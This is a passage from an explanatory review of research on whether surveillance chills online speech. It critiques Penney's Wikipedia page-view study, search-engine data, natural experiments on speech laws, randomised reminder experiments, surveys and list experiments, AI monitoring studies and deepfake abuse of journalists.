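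Another problem is that readers were moving to phones. The Signpost's otherwise admiring review, *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), noted that the study counted only desktop views. Salzberg estimated that the mobile share of Wikipedia traffic rose from about 12 per cent at the start of the study to 32 per cent at the end. If the terrorism articles followed the same pattern, their desktop views would have fallen by about 23 per cent over the period even if total readership had stayed level. This gradual shift could account for much of the later decline, but not for a sudden drop in one month. It also undermines the contrast with Wikipedia as a whole, which kept growing, because Penney's figures for the whole site included phones.

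Salzberg extended the data to 2018, with a rough adjustment for mobile use, and found that views in 2015 and 2016 were at or above their 2012–14 level. This is evidence against a permanent loss of readers, but not proof, because views also peaked around major terrorist attacks in those later years and might have risen further without a chill. To show that the chill lasted, Penney cited interviews and surveys in which people still described being cautious in 2015, but these cannot show whether fewer people were reading the 48 articles.

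Salzberg also criticised the choice of articles. He argued that the keyword list dated from 2011, so interest in its topics would fade, and that it missed newer subjects such as Syria. Penney replied that people could have accused him of bias if he had picked the articles himself, which seems right. Using a list that somebody else made for another purpose is a sensible safeguard, even if it brings in articles like "Nigeria" that few people would be afraid to read.

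Pooling the articles is harder to defend. Salzberg ran the same model on each article separately and got estimates of the same size, but they were less certain and some were no longer statistically significant. Penney maintained that adding the articles together removes random noise, but Salzberg's tests suggested that the differences between articles were systematic, as one would expect when a bombing leads people to read "ammonium nitrate" but not "Nigeria".

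The sudden drop is probably real, and a chilling effect may well have caused some of it. But the headline figures of 24 and 34 per cent almost certainly overstate that effect, and the evidence that it lasted is weak.

### Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had already looked for the same reaction in Google searches, and Penney adapted his design from theirs. They had people rate how likely each search term was to get them into trouble with the government or embarrass them, and compared searches for the sensitive terms with searches for neutral ones. Their 2017 version covers 41 countries and more than 520,000 observations. According to the summary in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, by Festic, Büchi and colleagues, searches fell for both kinds of sensitive term. Penney puts the reduction at about 5 per cent.

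Press reports about an early version were much more dramatic. One said that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called this "a wild exaggeration" and described a small but definite change, only in the United States. In a note published by Wittes (2014) in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker acknowledged that there were many possible reasons to expect no effect.

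The Google data also have drawbacks. They come from Google Trends, a public tool that reports a term's share of all searches, scaled from 0 to 100, rather than the number of searches. A term's share can therefore fall because people search more for other things, although the neutral terms help to detect this. Salzberg also noted that the effect appeared smaller, and not statistically significant, in an analysis by Marthews and Tucker that adjusted for additional variables. The effect is therefore less certain than half a million observations would normally make it, since they all depend on a single event.

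Sören Preibusch used a similar design to study searches on Microsoft's Bing and use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identities. Penney reports that behaviour changed immediately after the leaks but that the changes "faded quickly". Preibusch's data ended in January 2014, and he accepted that choosing Bing might have biased his results.

Others switched search engines. Rosso and colleagues (2020) studied weekly traffic from January 2012 to December 2015 to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises more privacy than Google. According to a summary by Festic and colleagues, Rosso and colleagues found a strong increase, with a break in the trend in June 2013. Some of these people may have used DuckDuckGo for the sensitive searches they no longer trusted to Google, in which case they lost some convenience but could still find the information. Switching may also last longer than avoiding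 risky searches, because people only have to switch once and don't have to keep remembering to be careful.

### New laws in Germany and Hong Kong

A new law is another kind of event. Its start date is known, and people can read about the threat in advance. If Schauer's account is right, a law against hate speech should also deter some people whose comments would be lawful.

Maaß and colleagues (2024) looked for self-censorship in response to Germany's NetzDG, a law meant to reduce hate speech on social media. They compared more than 7 million comments from before and after the law took effect, on ten public Facebook pages belonging to political parties and media outlets. The share of comments deleted per post rose slightly in the first two months, but Festic and colleagues report that neither the number of comments nor their tone gave any further sign of self-censorship.

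The study covered so many comments that it should have detected a large change on these pages. Its result is evidence against the view that any law on online speech will silence a lot of people. It is weaker evidence about quieter places, since people who argue on a party's public page may be bolder than most. Some people may also have commented more out of defiance, which would partly offset any drop among others in the totals.

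In Hong Kong, where the threat was far more severe, Mak and colleagues (2024) surveyed 504 people in two waves to compare their political engagement on Facebook before and after a national security law took effect. They found no direct chilling effect on expression. People who opposed the government feared the law more, and this fear was associated with stricter privacy management and more political engagement.

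This looks like the reactance described earlier, but other explanations are possible. People who tighten their privacy settings may then feel safe enough to speak, in which case the law changed who could hear them rather than how much they said. The people with the most to lose may also have refused to take part in a survey about politics, or dropped out between waves. And 504 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. Even so, the result suggests that researchers should not treat fear as evidence of silence, because a survey that measured only fear would have counted these opponents as chilled.

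### When the event is an AI system

None of the five before-and-after studies that Festic and colleagues list concerns the introduction of an AI system. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman came closer by linking Chinese local governments' purchases of facial recognition to records of unrest. They found that unrest led officials to buy more of the technology, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

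This order of events can make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. Officials who buy cameras at the height of a wave of protest will usually see fewer protests afterwards, because such waves die down anyway. Even if the cameras did reduce unrest, they may not have done so through fear. Police could have used them to identify and arrest organisers, who would then be absent because they were detained rather than afraid. To separate the effects of fear from those of arrests, researchers would need to know whether people whom the police never approached also stayed at home.

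A cleaner comparison comes from a much milder use of AI, a tool that the petition site Change.org introduced in 2023 to draft petitions from a short description of a cause. The tool launched fully in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before it reached Australia. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used this delay for a difference-in-differences analysis, with Australia as the unaffected group. They collected 1.5 million petitions and confirmed that trends in the four countries were parallel before the tool arrived.

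The tool made petitions longer and harder to read. The median length rose by about 54 words, from 110. Independent raters judged that petitions produced with access to the tool were better written and more persuasive on average. But the share that received a comment within a month fell by 2.5 percentage points, a change small enough to be chance, and the number of people taking part stayed about the same.

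The study does not test chilling effects, because nobody had reason to feel threatened by this tool. Participation stayed steady, so there is no sign that making writing easier drew in people who had been too unsure of themselves to start a petition. If they had stayed away because they feared a public response, a better draft would not have removed that fear.

Corpus and colleagues found that the average similarity between petitions on Change.org rose by 23 per cent. Variety fell because many petitioners had the same software write their drafts, but conformity under observation should look much the same. A researcher who used falling variety as a sign of fear would have found a chilling effect where there was none. As more people write with AI, it will be harder to use any measure of online blandness as evidence of a chill.

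### Motives and bundled events

Page views, however accurately counted, cannot show why readers left. The Intercept (2016) took Penney's results as evidence of fear. His raters did say they would be somewhat more likely to avoid the topics if they knew the government was watching, but he acknowledged that they were a different group from the readers. Some readers may have lost interest in terrorism once the Boston Marathon bombing was out of the news, and the traffic data cannot distinguish them from readers who were afraid.

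These studies also cannot easily show which part of an event people were reacting to. Snowden's leaks exposed several NSA programmes at once, and months of news coverage followed. The lawsuit concerned only one of them, Upstream, which intercepts traffic as it crosses the internet. Salzberg objected that nothing in the page views tied the drop to Upstream rather than to the other programmes, to British surveillance or to mistakes in the press. Penney conceded that a study of events outside the laboratory cannot fully separate such causes, but argued that it was enough that the coverage had mentioned this kind of monitoring.

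## Randomised experiments

Researchers can avoid many of the problems of the Snowden studies by randomly choosing which participants to remind of surveillance. The two groups will then have similar politics, habits and holidays on average, so any difference in what they do afterwards is probably due to the reminder. These experiments are less realistic, however, because universities may not threaten people with arrest to see how they react. Researchers instead use news articles, cookie notices and warnings that officials could read participants' answers. The results show whether such reminders make people hold back, but not how many people real surveillance silences.

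### Nineteen news articles in Switzerland

In September and October 2023, Festic and colleagues sent internet users in German-speaking Switzerland 19 prompts over six weeks. Each prompt consisted of a notification and a short news article on a sensitive subject, such as online dating or health apps. Every article had two versions, only one of which mentioned dataveillance. For example, one version of the abortion article covered new bans in American states, while the other covered women who were deleting their period-tracking apps for fear that the data could be used against them. For each prompt, every participant had a 70 per cent chance of getting the version that mentioned dataveillance.

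Participants thought the study was about reading news online. After each article they answered questions, some of which were there only to hide the real purpose. The analysis covers the 827 people who completed at least 12 prompts. This group still matched the Swiss-German online population in age, gender and education. The researchers dropped two topics, online grooming and household electricity use, because the dataveillance versions had not made readers feel more watched.

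The remaining 17 subjects gave these results:

| What participants did | Effect of a dataveillance article | Link with a person's total exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Rated how comfortable they would be sharing an opinion on the subject, from 1 to 5 | 0.17 points lower | −0.42 points, not statistically significant |
| Said whether they were comfortable searching for information on it and, if so, pasted in a result | Odds ratio 0.87 | −19 percentage points, significant |
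| Answered a personal question (for example, whether they had had a COVID vaccination) or said they were not comfortable answering | Odds ratio 0.77 | −3 percentage points, not significant |

An article about dataveillance made people less comfortable with all three activities. Each of these effects is unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. Women were 0.36 points less comfortable than men with sharing opinions, about twice the difference that the articles made.

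### Within-person and between-person effects

A within-person effect is a change in one person's behaviour between times of higher and lower exposure to a threat. Suppose a participant, Lena, rates her comfort at 3.2 on average after ordinary articles and 3.0 after articles about dataveillance. Her within-person effect is −0.2. Even if Lena is usually much more guarded than her neighbour, this doesn't distort the estimate, because her usual guardedness affects both averages equally.

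A between-person effect is a difference in behaviour between people with more and people with less exposure. Festic and colleagues looked for one by calculating the share of each person's prompts that mentioned dataveillance and comparing it with the person's average answers. The last column of the table shows the predicted gap between somebody who always got the dataveillance version and somebody who never did. The association was significant only for searching. Festic and colleagues conclude that chilling effects are mainly momentary reactions, which do not necessarily grow into stable differences between people.

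The experiment can hardly settle that question, because chance gave nearly everyone a similar number of dataveillance articles. Of the people who answered all 19 prompts, about four in five would have got between 11 and 15. With so little variation, the between-person estimates are very uncertain. The estimate of −0.42 for sharing opinions has a margin of error of about half a point either way, so it is compatible with no effect and also with one several times larger than the within-person effect. Each person's average also includes the answers given straight after dataveillance articles, so even a purely momentary reaction of −0.17 should have produced a between-person difference of about −0.17, which the study was too imprecise to detect.

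The within-person estimate would also understate a lasting chill. If one article makes Lena cautious for a week, she will still be cautious when the next ordinary article arrives, and the gap between her two averages will shrink. Because 70 per cent of articles mentioned dataveillance, most ordinary ones came soon after a reminder.

The trends over the six weeks were mixed and do not clearly show a growing chill. Participants felt increasingly watched, but their comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points, which is more than a single dataveillance article lowered it. Their comfort with disclosing personal information fell, and searching showed no clear trend. The passage of time was not randomised, so these trends may simply reflect people getting used to the questions.

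### What an odds ratio means

Searching and disclosing had yes-or-no outcomes, so the researchers reported odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

An odds ratio of 0.87 means that a dataveillance article multiplied the odds of being comfortable with a search by 0.87. Suppose somebody has a 60 per cent chance of being comfortable. The odds are 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5, and the article reduces them to 1.5 × 0.87 = 1.305, which is a chance of 1.305 / 2.305, or about 56.6 per cent. In this example, a 13 per cent fall in the odds lowers the chance by about 3.4 percentage points.

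An odds ratio without a baseline is a poor guide to how many people are holding back, because the same ratio can produce very different changes from different starting points. The ratio for disclosure, 0.77, would lower a person's probability of disclosing from 60 per cent to 53.6 per cent, but from 95 per cent only to 93.6 per cent.

The odds ratio also doesn't give the exact effect of an article on the share of the Swiss who are comfortable with a search, because the model estimates the change in odds for a given person, and people start from different places. If everyone had a 60 per cent chance of being comfortable, an odds ratio of 0.87 would lower the share to 56.6 per cent, a fall of 3.4 points. If half the population had a 30 per cent chance and the other half a 90 per cent chance, the average would still start at 60, but the same ratio would lower the two halves to 27.2 and 88.7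 per cent. The new average would be 57.9, a fall of about 2 points. Participants in the experiment did differ a great deal in how comfortable they were to begin with, so any population figure drawn from these ratios is approximate.

### How far to trust the Swiss results

The opinion question asked only how comfortable people would feel, and people who feel uneasy about posting may still post. The search and disclosure questions came closer to measuring behaviour, because participants had to paste in a result or give a real answer. But refusing to tell researchers about a vaccination is very different from dropping out of a debate.

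A bigger puzzle is why the dataveillance articles made people less comfortable sharing opinions. According to the theory, they should first have made people feel watched, but that feeling hardly differed between the groups. On a five-point scale with statements such as "My every move is watched online", the average was 3.77 after dataveillance articles and 3.69 after the others. Statistical adjustment reduced the difference to 0.04. Comfort with sharing opinions fell by four times as much.

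One possible explanation is that the scale was too general. A single article is unlikely to change a belief about every move one makes online, but an article about period-tracking apps can give people a specific reason to keep quiet about that subject. Participants would then have been responding to a particular risk, which is still a chilling effect but not quite the one in the model. Or they may have found the dataveillance articles more unpleasant to read. The two excluded topics could have helped explain the result. If comfort had fallen for them as well, something other than a stronger sense of being watched must have caused the drop.

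Festic and colleagues argue that they probably underestimated the chilling effect, because everyone in Switzerland already lives with dataveillance and the experiment measured only the effect of one more reminder. In focus groups the following spring, some of the 33 participants said they held back more in everyday life than in the study, because they trusted the university. Nobody had guessed what the experiment was about, which makes it less likely that people gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

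These are good reasons to think that the total effect of living with dataveillance exceeds 0.17 points. It is less clear that the experiment underestimated the effect of an ordinary news story. Participants answered questions about a subject right after reading an article that linked it to surveillance, whereas most people who read such an article do something else before they next post about the subject. By the time of the focus groups, participants also knew what the researchers were studying, which may have led them to recall more self-censorship.

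Reactions varied from person to person. In the model, most individual effects on sharing opinions lie between −0.50 and +0.17. If they follow a bell curve, about one person in six became more comfortable sharing opinions after reading about dataveillance. The researchers call this a "warming effect" and suggest reactance as an explanation. They planned to hold separate focus groups for people who showed no chill, but nobody qualified. This is less striking than it sounds, because with three outcomes and fewer than 20 prompts, nearly everyone will show a dip somewhere by chance.

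There was no evidence that any group was more susceptible than others. Women, older people and people with less education were less comfortable sharing opinions and searching in general, but there was no sign that the articles affected their willingness to share opinions more than other people's. The models comparing the groups' reactions for searching and disclosing failed to produce usable estimates, so the groups may still differ in those reactions.

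### Reminders that the state is watching

Elizabeth Stoycheff ran an influential earlier experiment in January 2015, described in Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*. She told 121 of her 255 American participants, three times, that the National Security Agency monitored citizens online and that the study could not prevent this. She then showed all 255 an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State and asked how likely they were to comment on it, share it, like it or write a post of their own.

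The reminder had no significant effect overall. It also had no significant effect on people who thought most Americans disagreed with them, although the spiral of silence predicts one. The chill on minority views appeared only when Stoycheff also took into account whether people thought surveillance was justified. Those who accepted it as necessary conformed when reminded of it. This result is intriguing, because one might expect opponents of surveillance to be the most afraid, but it is fragile. Splitting 255 people by reminder, opinion and attitude to surveillance leaves few in each group. Stoycheff also asked about attitudes to surveillance after giving the reminder, which may have influenced the answers.

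*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) had about twenty times as many participants and a more dangerous setting. Karpa surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023, less than two years after the authorities had arrested thousands and killed hundreds during protests. People there must register their SIM cards with an identity document. In 2019 the government also made internet users install a certificate that could decrypt their traffic, though the certificate remained active for only about three weeks.

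Karpa measured how often people answered questions on sensitive subjects. Before the questions, some participants read that the government might be able to access information about their online activity, others read that encryption kept their answers confidential, and a control group read neither message. The message about government access reduced the response rate by 3.3 percentage points on average, with a reduction of 4.2 points for domestic politics and between 2.5 and 3.1 points for geopolitical subjects.

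The experiment recorded whether people skipped questions, not whether they said they would, so it is some of the best evidence that a reminder of surveillance can silence people. Kazakhs already know that the state may be watching, which may explain why the effect was not larger in such a repressive country. The most fearful people in the control group may have skipped questions even without a reminder. Karpa recruited participants through advertisements on social media, and the most frightened people may never have clicked on one.

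The effect was 6.1 points among people who regularly followed foreign media and 0.9 points among everyone else. Karpa attributes this to well-informed people knowing better which subjects are dangerous. This is plausible, but the experiment did not randomly assign people to follow foreign media, so those who did may differ in other ways, such as having more critical opinions to hide.

The promise of encryption had no detectable effect. This is some evidence against the idea that anonymity lets people speak freely, but that idea assumes people believe they are anonymous. Kazakhs who remember the decryption certificate have little reason to believe such a promise from a stranger's survey.

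### Cookies, advertising and consent

Companies remind people of surveillance far more often than governments do, usually through a cookie notice. In an experiment Stoycheff published in 2023, 540 Americans saw a website policy that mentioned either cookies or content moderation. Both policies made people feel worse, but only the mention of cookies had a chilling effect on political expression. In *Browser cookies make people more cautious online, study finds*, an article in The Conversation, she writes that the cookie notice caused anger and fear, and that people who saw it said they were less inclined to voice opinions, look things up or challenge prevailing views.

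Some participants also read that the cookies or the moderation served national security. This made them less afraid in some respects but did not reduce the chilling effect, so fear may not be the main cause. Daoust-Braun and colleagues summarise the experiment as linking self-restriction to fear or anger. An angry person may avoid a website out of protest, and a researcher who asked only about willingness to post could not distinguish this from a chilling effect.

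The type of data collection also matters. In *Ethical side-effect of dataveillance in advertising* (2024), Joanna Strycharz and Claire Segijn combined a survey with an experiment on 536 American and Dutch people. They compared online profiling with watermarking, in which a hidden signal in a television programme lets a phone detect what its owner is watching. Watermarking accounted for most of the chilling effects. People may have grown used to profiling, or they may find a phone listening to their living room creepier.

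The effects were more common in the United States than in the Netherlands, and Strycharz and Segijn point to differences in culture and regulation. Strict European privacy law may reassure people. However, researchers cannot randomly assign people to a country as they can to a notice, so other differences between the two populations could explain the result.

If reminders chill people, teaching them about data collection might do the same. *Is knowledge power?* (Stubenvoll and Binder, 2024) tested this with 500 Austrian students, most of them women, and measured their behaviour from browser histories. Some students learned facts about data collection, and others learned how to protect themselves. Neither kind of knowledge significantly changed their behaviour, and the group that learned facts reported less of a chill over time.

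This null result deserves weight because it doesn't rest only on what people said they would do. But the experiment tested lessons, which can reassure people as well as alarm them. Someone who learns what a cookie records, for example, may stop imagining that it records everything. Students are also younger and better educated than most people, and in Switzerland younger and better-educated people were the most at ease online. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the Swiss one, but it counts against the view that anything that makes people think about surveillance will have a chilling effect.

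In *Sharing is Daring*, Hermstrüwer and Dickert combined elements of a laboratory and a field experiment and found that people conformed more to social norms when they had a prominent option to consent to sharing their information. They warn that notice and consent can cause the effects that privacy law is meant to curb. Their study is one of the few to support the conformity theory with people's actual choices.

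### Rules about language

Stoycheff found that a content-moderation notice upset people without chilling them, which gives the sceptics some support. Suneal Bedi, a scholar of business law, went further in 2021 and questioned whether chilling effects happen as courts imagine them. He complained that earlier researchers had mostly asked people what they would do under imaginary rules, so he imposed real rules and examined what people wrote.

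Bedi paid 318 Americans $2 each to write an extremely negative review of a recent restaurant meal. One group had no restrictions, another had to avoid ten specific words, such as "putrid" and "vile", and a third had to avoid foul, racially charged or offensive language in general. Anyone who broke the rules would lose the $2. In a trial run, nobody had used the forbidden language, so the rules should not have changed the reviews unless they had a chilling effect.

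Software then scored the emotional tone of the reviews, with higher scores for more positive writing. The average was 23.9 without restrictions, 29.2 with the list of words and 34.6 with the vague rule. People under the vague rule used more positive words, but no fewer negative ones. Bedi then showed 30 of the reviews to 146 other people, and the reviews from all three groups put them off the restaurants equally. He concluded that the rules had changed the wording but not the message.

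Bedi's report that the list of words also had a significant effect on tone looks like an error. His figures imply that the difference between the group given the list and the unrestricted group was only about one and a half times its standard error, and researchers usually look for a ratio of about two. If the list, which was the clear rule, had no reliable effect, then only the vague rule made people more cautious, and the experiment supports Schauer's theory better than Bedi suggests.

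The unchanged message is reassuring about restaurant reviews, but the finding may not apply much beyond them. Bedi told participants to be as negative as possible, and they would lose their pay if they wrote nothing, whereas someone thinking of criticising an employer can stay silent. The stakes were also tiny compared with losing an account that a business depends on. But the result suggests that a change in tone that researchers measure may be harmless, and that they should check whether readers still get the point.

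Bedi told some participants that the restrictions existed because his text-analysis software could not handle certain words. Their reviews were much like those of participants who got no explanation, so giving a technical reason for the restrictions did not soften their effect. This was a minor part of the experiment, however, and is weak evidence of how people would react to an AI moderator that judged their opinions.

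### When the watcher is a machine

Participants in these experiments thought about governments, companies or rules, with AI at most in the background. Even with the Swiss articles, which concerned automated data collection, researchers cannot separate fear of the software from fear of the organisations that use it. To isolate the role of AI, researchers need to keep the monitoring the same and change only who, or what, seems to be doing it.

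Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek published four experiments on supervision at work in 2024. In one task, people thought up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or an AI appeared to monitor them. Both told participants they should be producing more ideas. Those who believed an AI was watching came up with fewer ideas and criticised the monitoring more than those watched by the research assistant. In other experiments, people who recalled or imagined supervision by an algorithm felt less autonomous and were more inclined to resist it.

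This is evidence that an AI watcher can be worse than a human one, but not necessarily that it is more chilling. People who produce fewer ideas may be afraid of a bad evaluation, or they may resent the machine and stop trying. The comparison was between two kinds of monitoring, so it also does not show how much either inhibits people compared with no monitoring.

Roshni Raveendhran and Nathanael Fast had found the opposite in 2021. People in their experiments were more willing to accept tracking of their behaviour when only technology was involved, because they worried less about being judged. The purpose of the monitoring may explain much of the disagreement. People resisted algorithmic supervision less when Schlund and Zitek described it as a way to help workers develop rather than to evaluate them.

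People can also be more open with a machine than with a person. In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues had participants answer health-screening questions from a virtual interviewer. They told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a human did. Those who thought a computer was in control were less afraid of disclosing personal information and tried less hard to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

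A person who would hide heavy drinking from a doctor may admit it to a chatbot, so replacing a human listener with an AI can reduce self-censorship. But this probably depends on the person believing that nobody is judging them. In 2014 people could reasonably assume that a computer did not really understand what they told it, whereas a modern chatbot can summarise a conversation, draw conclusions about the user and pass them on. People who expect an employer or the police to see the transcript have much less reason to speak freely, even if no human is listening at the time.

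## Surveys and interviews

The experiments measured how people who already live with surveillance respond to one more reminder of it. To learn how much people hold back in total, researchers usually have to ask them. Surveys and interviews can also reach people whom researchers could not ethically experiment on, such as activists whom the police are following. But respondents have to estimate the counterfactual themselves. To answer "Do you post less because somebody might be watching?", they have to remember what they posted, imagine what they would have posted otherwise, and identify the reason for the difference.

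### How researchers ask

Some questions are hypothetical. Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, described surveillance by companies and states and asked people how they would react. In the Pew survey mentioned earlier (Hampton et al., 2014), Americans said how willing they would be to discuss Snowden's revelations in various settings. Even people who have never faced the threat can answer such questions, but respondents can easily say they would be careful without having to act on it.

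Other questions are about real behaviour. In autumn 2023, Daoust-Braun and colleagues surveyed 898 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. They first told respondents that the possibility of surveillance deters some people from certain online activities, then asked how often this applied to them, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). This wording ties the restraint to surveillance and makes it less embarrassing to admit. But it also hints at an answer, because it offers surveillance as a respectable explanation to people who have no particular reason for rarely posting.

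The willingness-to-self-censor scale, which Andrew Hayes and colleagues published in 2005, measures a personality trait, the tendency to keep quiet when others are likely to disagree. People rate their agreement with eight statements, for example about how hard they find it to speak up in such situations. None of the statements is about surveillance, so the scale cannot detect a chilling effect on its own, but it can help to rule out temperament as an explanation. If two towns have the same average score and people speak less freely in the one with face-scanning cameras, this trait probably doesn't explain the difference.

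### Why the answers may be wrong

Hardly any respondents can recall a comment that they briefly considered months ago but did not post, so they answer from a general impression of themselves, which a recent data scandal may have influenced.

Respondents may also overstate how much they were chilled. Daniel Solove, whom Murray and colleagues quote, pointed out that if we take people's word for it, anyone can establish a chilling effect by claiming to have been chilled. He also thought it impractical to demand proof, because it will often be impossible to produce. Campaigners against surveillance have a reason to exaggerate, and other people may prefer to seem prudent rather than admit that they had nothing to say.

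Errors in the other direction are just as likely. If Penney is right that people under observation conform, many will do so without noticing. An employee who praises a new policy in the staff chat may come to believe that she likes it, and would then truthfully report no self-censorship.

People who censor themselves out of fear may also hide it from researchers. The Kazakhs who skipped political questions after a reminder of government access would probably have been reluctant to explain why. Some frightened people never take part in a study at all. For *'I started seeing shadows everywhere'*, Stevens, Fussey and colleagues sought interviews with Zimbabweans whom the state had watched, but several people declined or did not reply.

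There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. People in Zurich risk little by exaggerating how much they censor themselves, while people in Harare have good reason to hide it, so researchers who asked the same question in both cities could conclude that the chilling effect was stronger in Zurich.

### List experiments

A list experiment makes it safer to answer honestly, because respondents see a list of statements and report only how many are true of them.

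Suppose researchers randomly divide 2,000 people into two equal groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I bought a train ticket online last month" and "I have kept bees". The second group sees the same four and a fifth: "I have kept a political opinion off the internet because the authorities might see it." The first group reports an average of 2.1 true statements and the second an average of 2.4. Because the groups are otherwise alike, the fifth statement must account for the difference:

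share who held back = 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3, or 30 per cent

If only 18 per cent of similar people admit to this when asked directly, about 12 per cent are presumably hiding it.

This protection makes the estimate much less precise, because the harmless statements add random variation. If individual counts typically differ from the average by about 1, the 30 per cent estimate has a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points. Asking all 2,000 people directly would give a margin of 2 points. The list experiment would need about 19 times as many respondents to match that precision. The method also cannot identify which individuals held back.

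At least one of the harmless statements should apply to almost nobody, such as the one about bees, because a person who answers "five" reveals that the sensitive statement is true of her. Adding that fifth statement must not change how people count the other four. A very frightened person may also answer "one" whatever the truth.

A list experiment also helps only when respondents know the answer but are afraid to give it, not when they have forgotten it or misjudge their own motives. It is therefore a good tool for Kazakhstan but a poor one for Switzerland, where people can safely admit that they are cautious about cookies.

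### What internet users report

In a Swiss survey that Michael Latzer and colleagues published in 2020, between 20 and 45 per cent of users reported holding back, depending on the activity. By 2025, a majority said that they did so at least occasionally, according to Daoust-Braun and colleagues. Their own survey shows how much the activity matters:

| Activity online | Average restraint because of surveillance (1–5) | Average agreement that it can have bad consequences (1–5) | Share who feel a strong need to do it |
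|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 2.4 | 2.6 | 87% |
| Expressing opinions | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5% |
| Disclosing personal information | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6% |

The last column makes the first harder to interpret, because people who don't want to post have little to suppress. The average respondent said that surveillance sometimes stopped them from expressing themselves online, but four in five felt little or no need to express opinions there. People who felt more need to express their opinions also reported less restraint. This would be expected if some of the others were content to stay silent and agreed that surveillance was the reason only because it sounded plausible.

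A gloomier interpretation is that years of being tracked have worn away the wish to speak. Rautenberg and Murray fear this kind of slow change. Researchers can't tell which interpretation is right from a survey at a single point in time, but they could follow teenagers from their first social media account and see whether the wish to speak fades faster in those who feel more watched.

Respondents who more often noticed, discussed or thought about data collection reported more restraint. Each extra point on the six-point scale measuring this frequency was associated with 0.14 to 0.20 extra points of restraint, after adjustment for age, gender, education and general worries about privacy. All these factors together explained only 13 to 17 per cent of the variation in restraint. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because cautious people may pay more attention to news about surveillance.

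Daoust-Braun and colleagues also tested whether Anna's need to search and Max's obligation to comment would keep them from holding back. They found no sign of this, as the link between noticing surveillance and holding back was about as strong in people with strong motives as in people with weak ones. But nearly everybody felt a need to search and hardly anybody felt a need to post, which left few people to compare, so they could easily have missed a modest protective effect.

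Before the survey, the respondents had taken part in the six-week Swiss experiment. Its articles may have made them think more about surveillance, and report more restraint, than they otherwise would have.

For *Silence and Noise*, Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026) collected 390 survey responses from social media users, who gave their private opinions on subjects such as climate change and separately described what they expressed in public. The researchers could then work out the gap between the two themselves, which spared respondents some of the guesswork. They could also distinguish people who said nothing from people who posted a softened version of their opinion, whom a simple count of posts would record as speaking freely.

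Users with larger audiences, and those who expected less support, were less likely to express an opinion. Those who did speak would often shift towards what they thought was the group's view. The audience was other users, so this fits the spiral of silence and Penney's conformity theory better than fear of the state. But tact would produce some of the same pattern. For example, a man might tone down his views on religion because his grandmother reads his posts, and few people would call that a harm.

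### Do people behave as they say?

The surveys and the experiment by Festic and colleagues found effects in the same direction, and roughly the same activities were most affected in both. Swiss users report more restraint in disclosing personal information than in searching, and in the experiment, articles about dataveillance also reduced disclosure somewhat more than searching.

The survey and the experiment differ on who is affected. In the survey, women reported about a quarter of a point more restraint than men in expressing opinions, and a 70-year-old about 0.6 points more than a 30-year-old. The experiment found no sign that reminders of surveillance affected women's or older people's willingness to share opinions more than other people's. The survey question was meant to measure only restraint due to surveillance, but it seems to have picked up some general reticence as well.

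The findings appear to disagree most about the size of the effect. Most Swiss users say they sometimes hold back, whereas the experiments found changes of a few percentage points. Part of this gap comes from comparing the share of people who are ever affected with the share of activity that is lost. If all users post equally often and 60 per cent of them each drop one post in 20, the total number of posts falls by only 3 per cent.

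Other disagreements are harder to explain away. The Austrian students who learned facts about data collection reported less of a chill but did not significantly change what they browsed, and in Hong Kong fear of the security law was associated with more political engagement. Self-reports are therefore more useful for learning which subjects people avoid, and why, than for estimating how much speech has disappeared.

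### When an AI tool gives the warning

A language model can now also estimate how exposed a person is by reading a draft post and calculating roughly how many people share the details in it. For example, about 170 million people in the United States are women, and around 11 million of them play tennis. Adding an age, a state and a particular tennis court could reduce the number to a handful.

In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, Krsek, Ritter and colleagues (2026) studied how people might react to such estimates. They drew comic strips in which a character wants to post something personal on Reddit, where most people use pseudonyms, and sees one of five versions of the warning. Each of 44 Reddit users then completed three of the stories by imagining what the character would think and do.

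In 74 per cent of the outcomes participants imagined, the warning made the character more aware of the risk. Most described moderate editing that kept the point of the post. In 79 of the 132 stories, the character avoided being identified. But participants also imagined characters who became anxious or censored themselves unnecessarily. Krsek and colleagues recommend that such tools suggest safer wording or another place to seek help.

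Asking about a character has some of the advantages of a list experiment, because participants don't have to reveal anything about their own posts. However, people asked to finish a comic about a warning will naturally write a story in which the warning has an effect. Real users may dismiss it, as they do cookie notices. The study suggests ways people could react, but its 44 participants were too few, and too far from a real decision, to show how often people would react in those ways.

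The example also shows why a count of withheld details would be a bad measure of harm. A woman who asks for advice about a violent partner loses very little by leaving out the name of her town, but if the warning frightens her into not asking, she may lose advice she needs. The tool will then have harmed her even if its estimate was correct.

### Deepfakes and the abuse of women in public life

Karen Davila presents the news and hosts political discussions on Philippine television. She has seen deepfakes of herself selling dubious health products and financial schemes, walking out of the studio and fighting with politicians, according to UN Women's *'The goal is silence'* (2026). Appearing on television is still central to her work. A survey that asked only whether she censored herself would not measure any effect of the fakes on her viewers' trust in her.

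UN Women and its partners conducted the main survey of such abuse in 2025. The partners include the European Commission, UNESCO and researchers from City St George's, University of London, according to UN Women Australia's *Seven in ten women human rights defenders, activists and journalists report online*. The survey is the basis of two reports. The second, UN Women's *Tipping point*, covers online violence in the age of AI.

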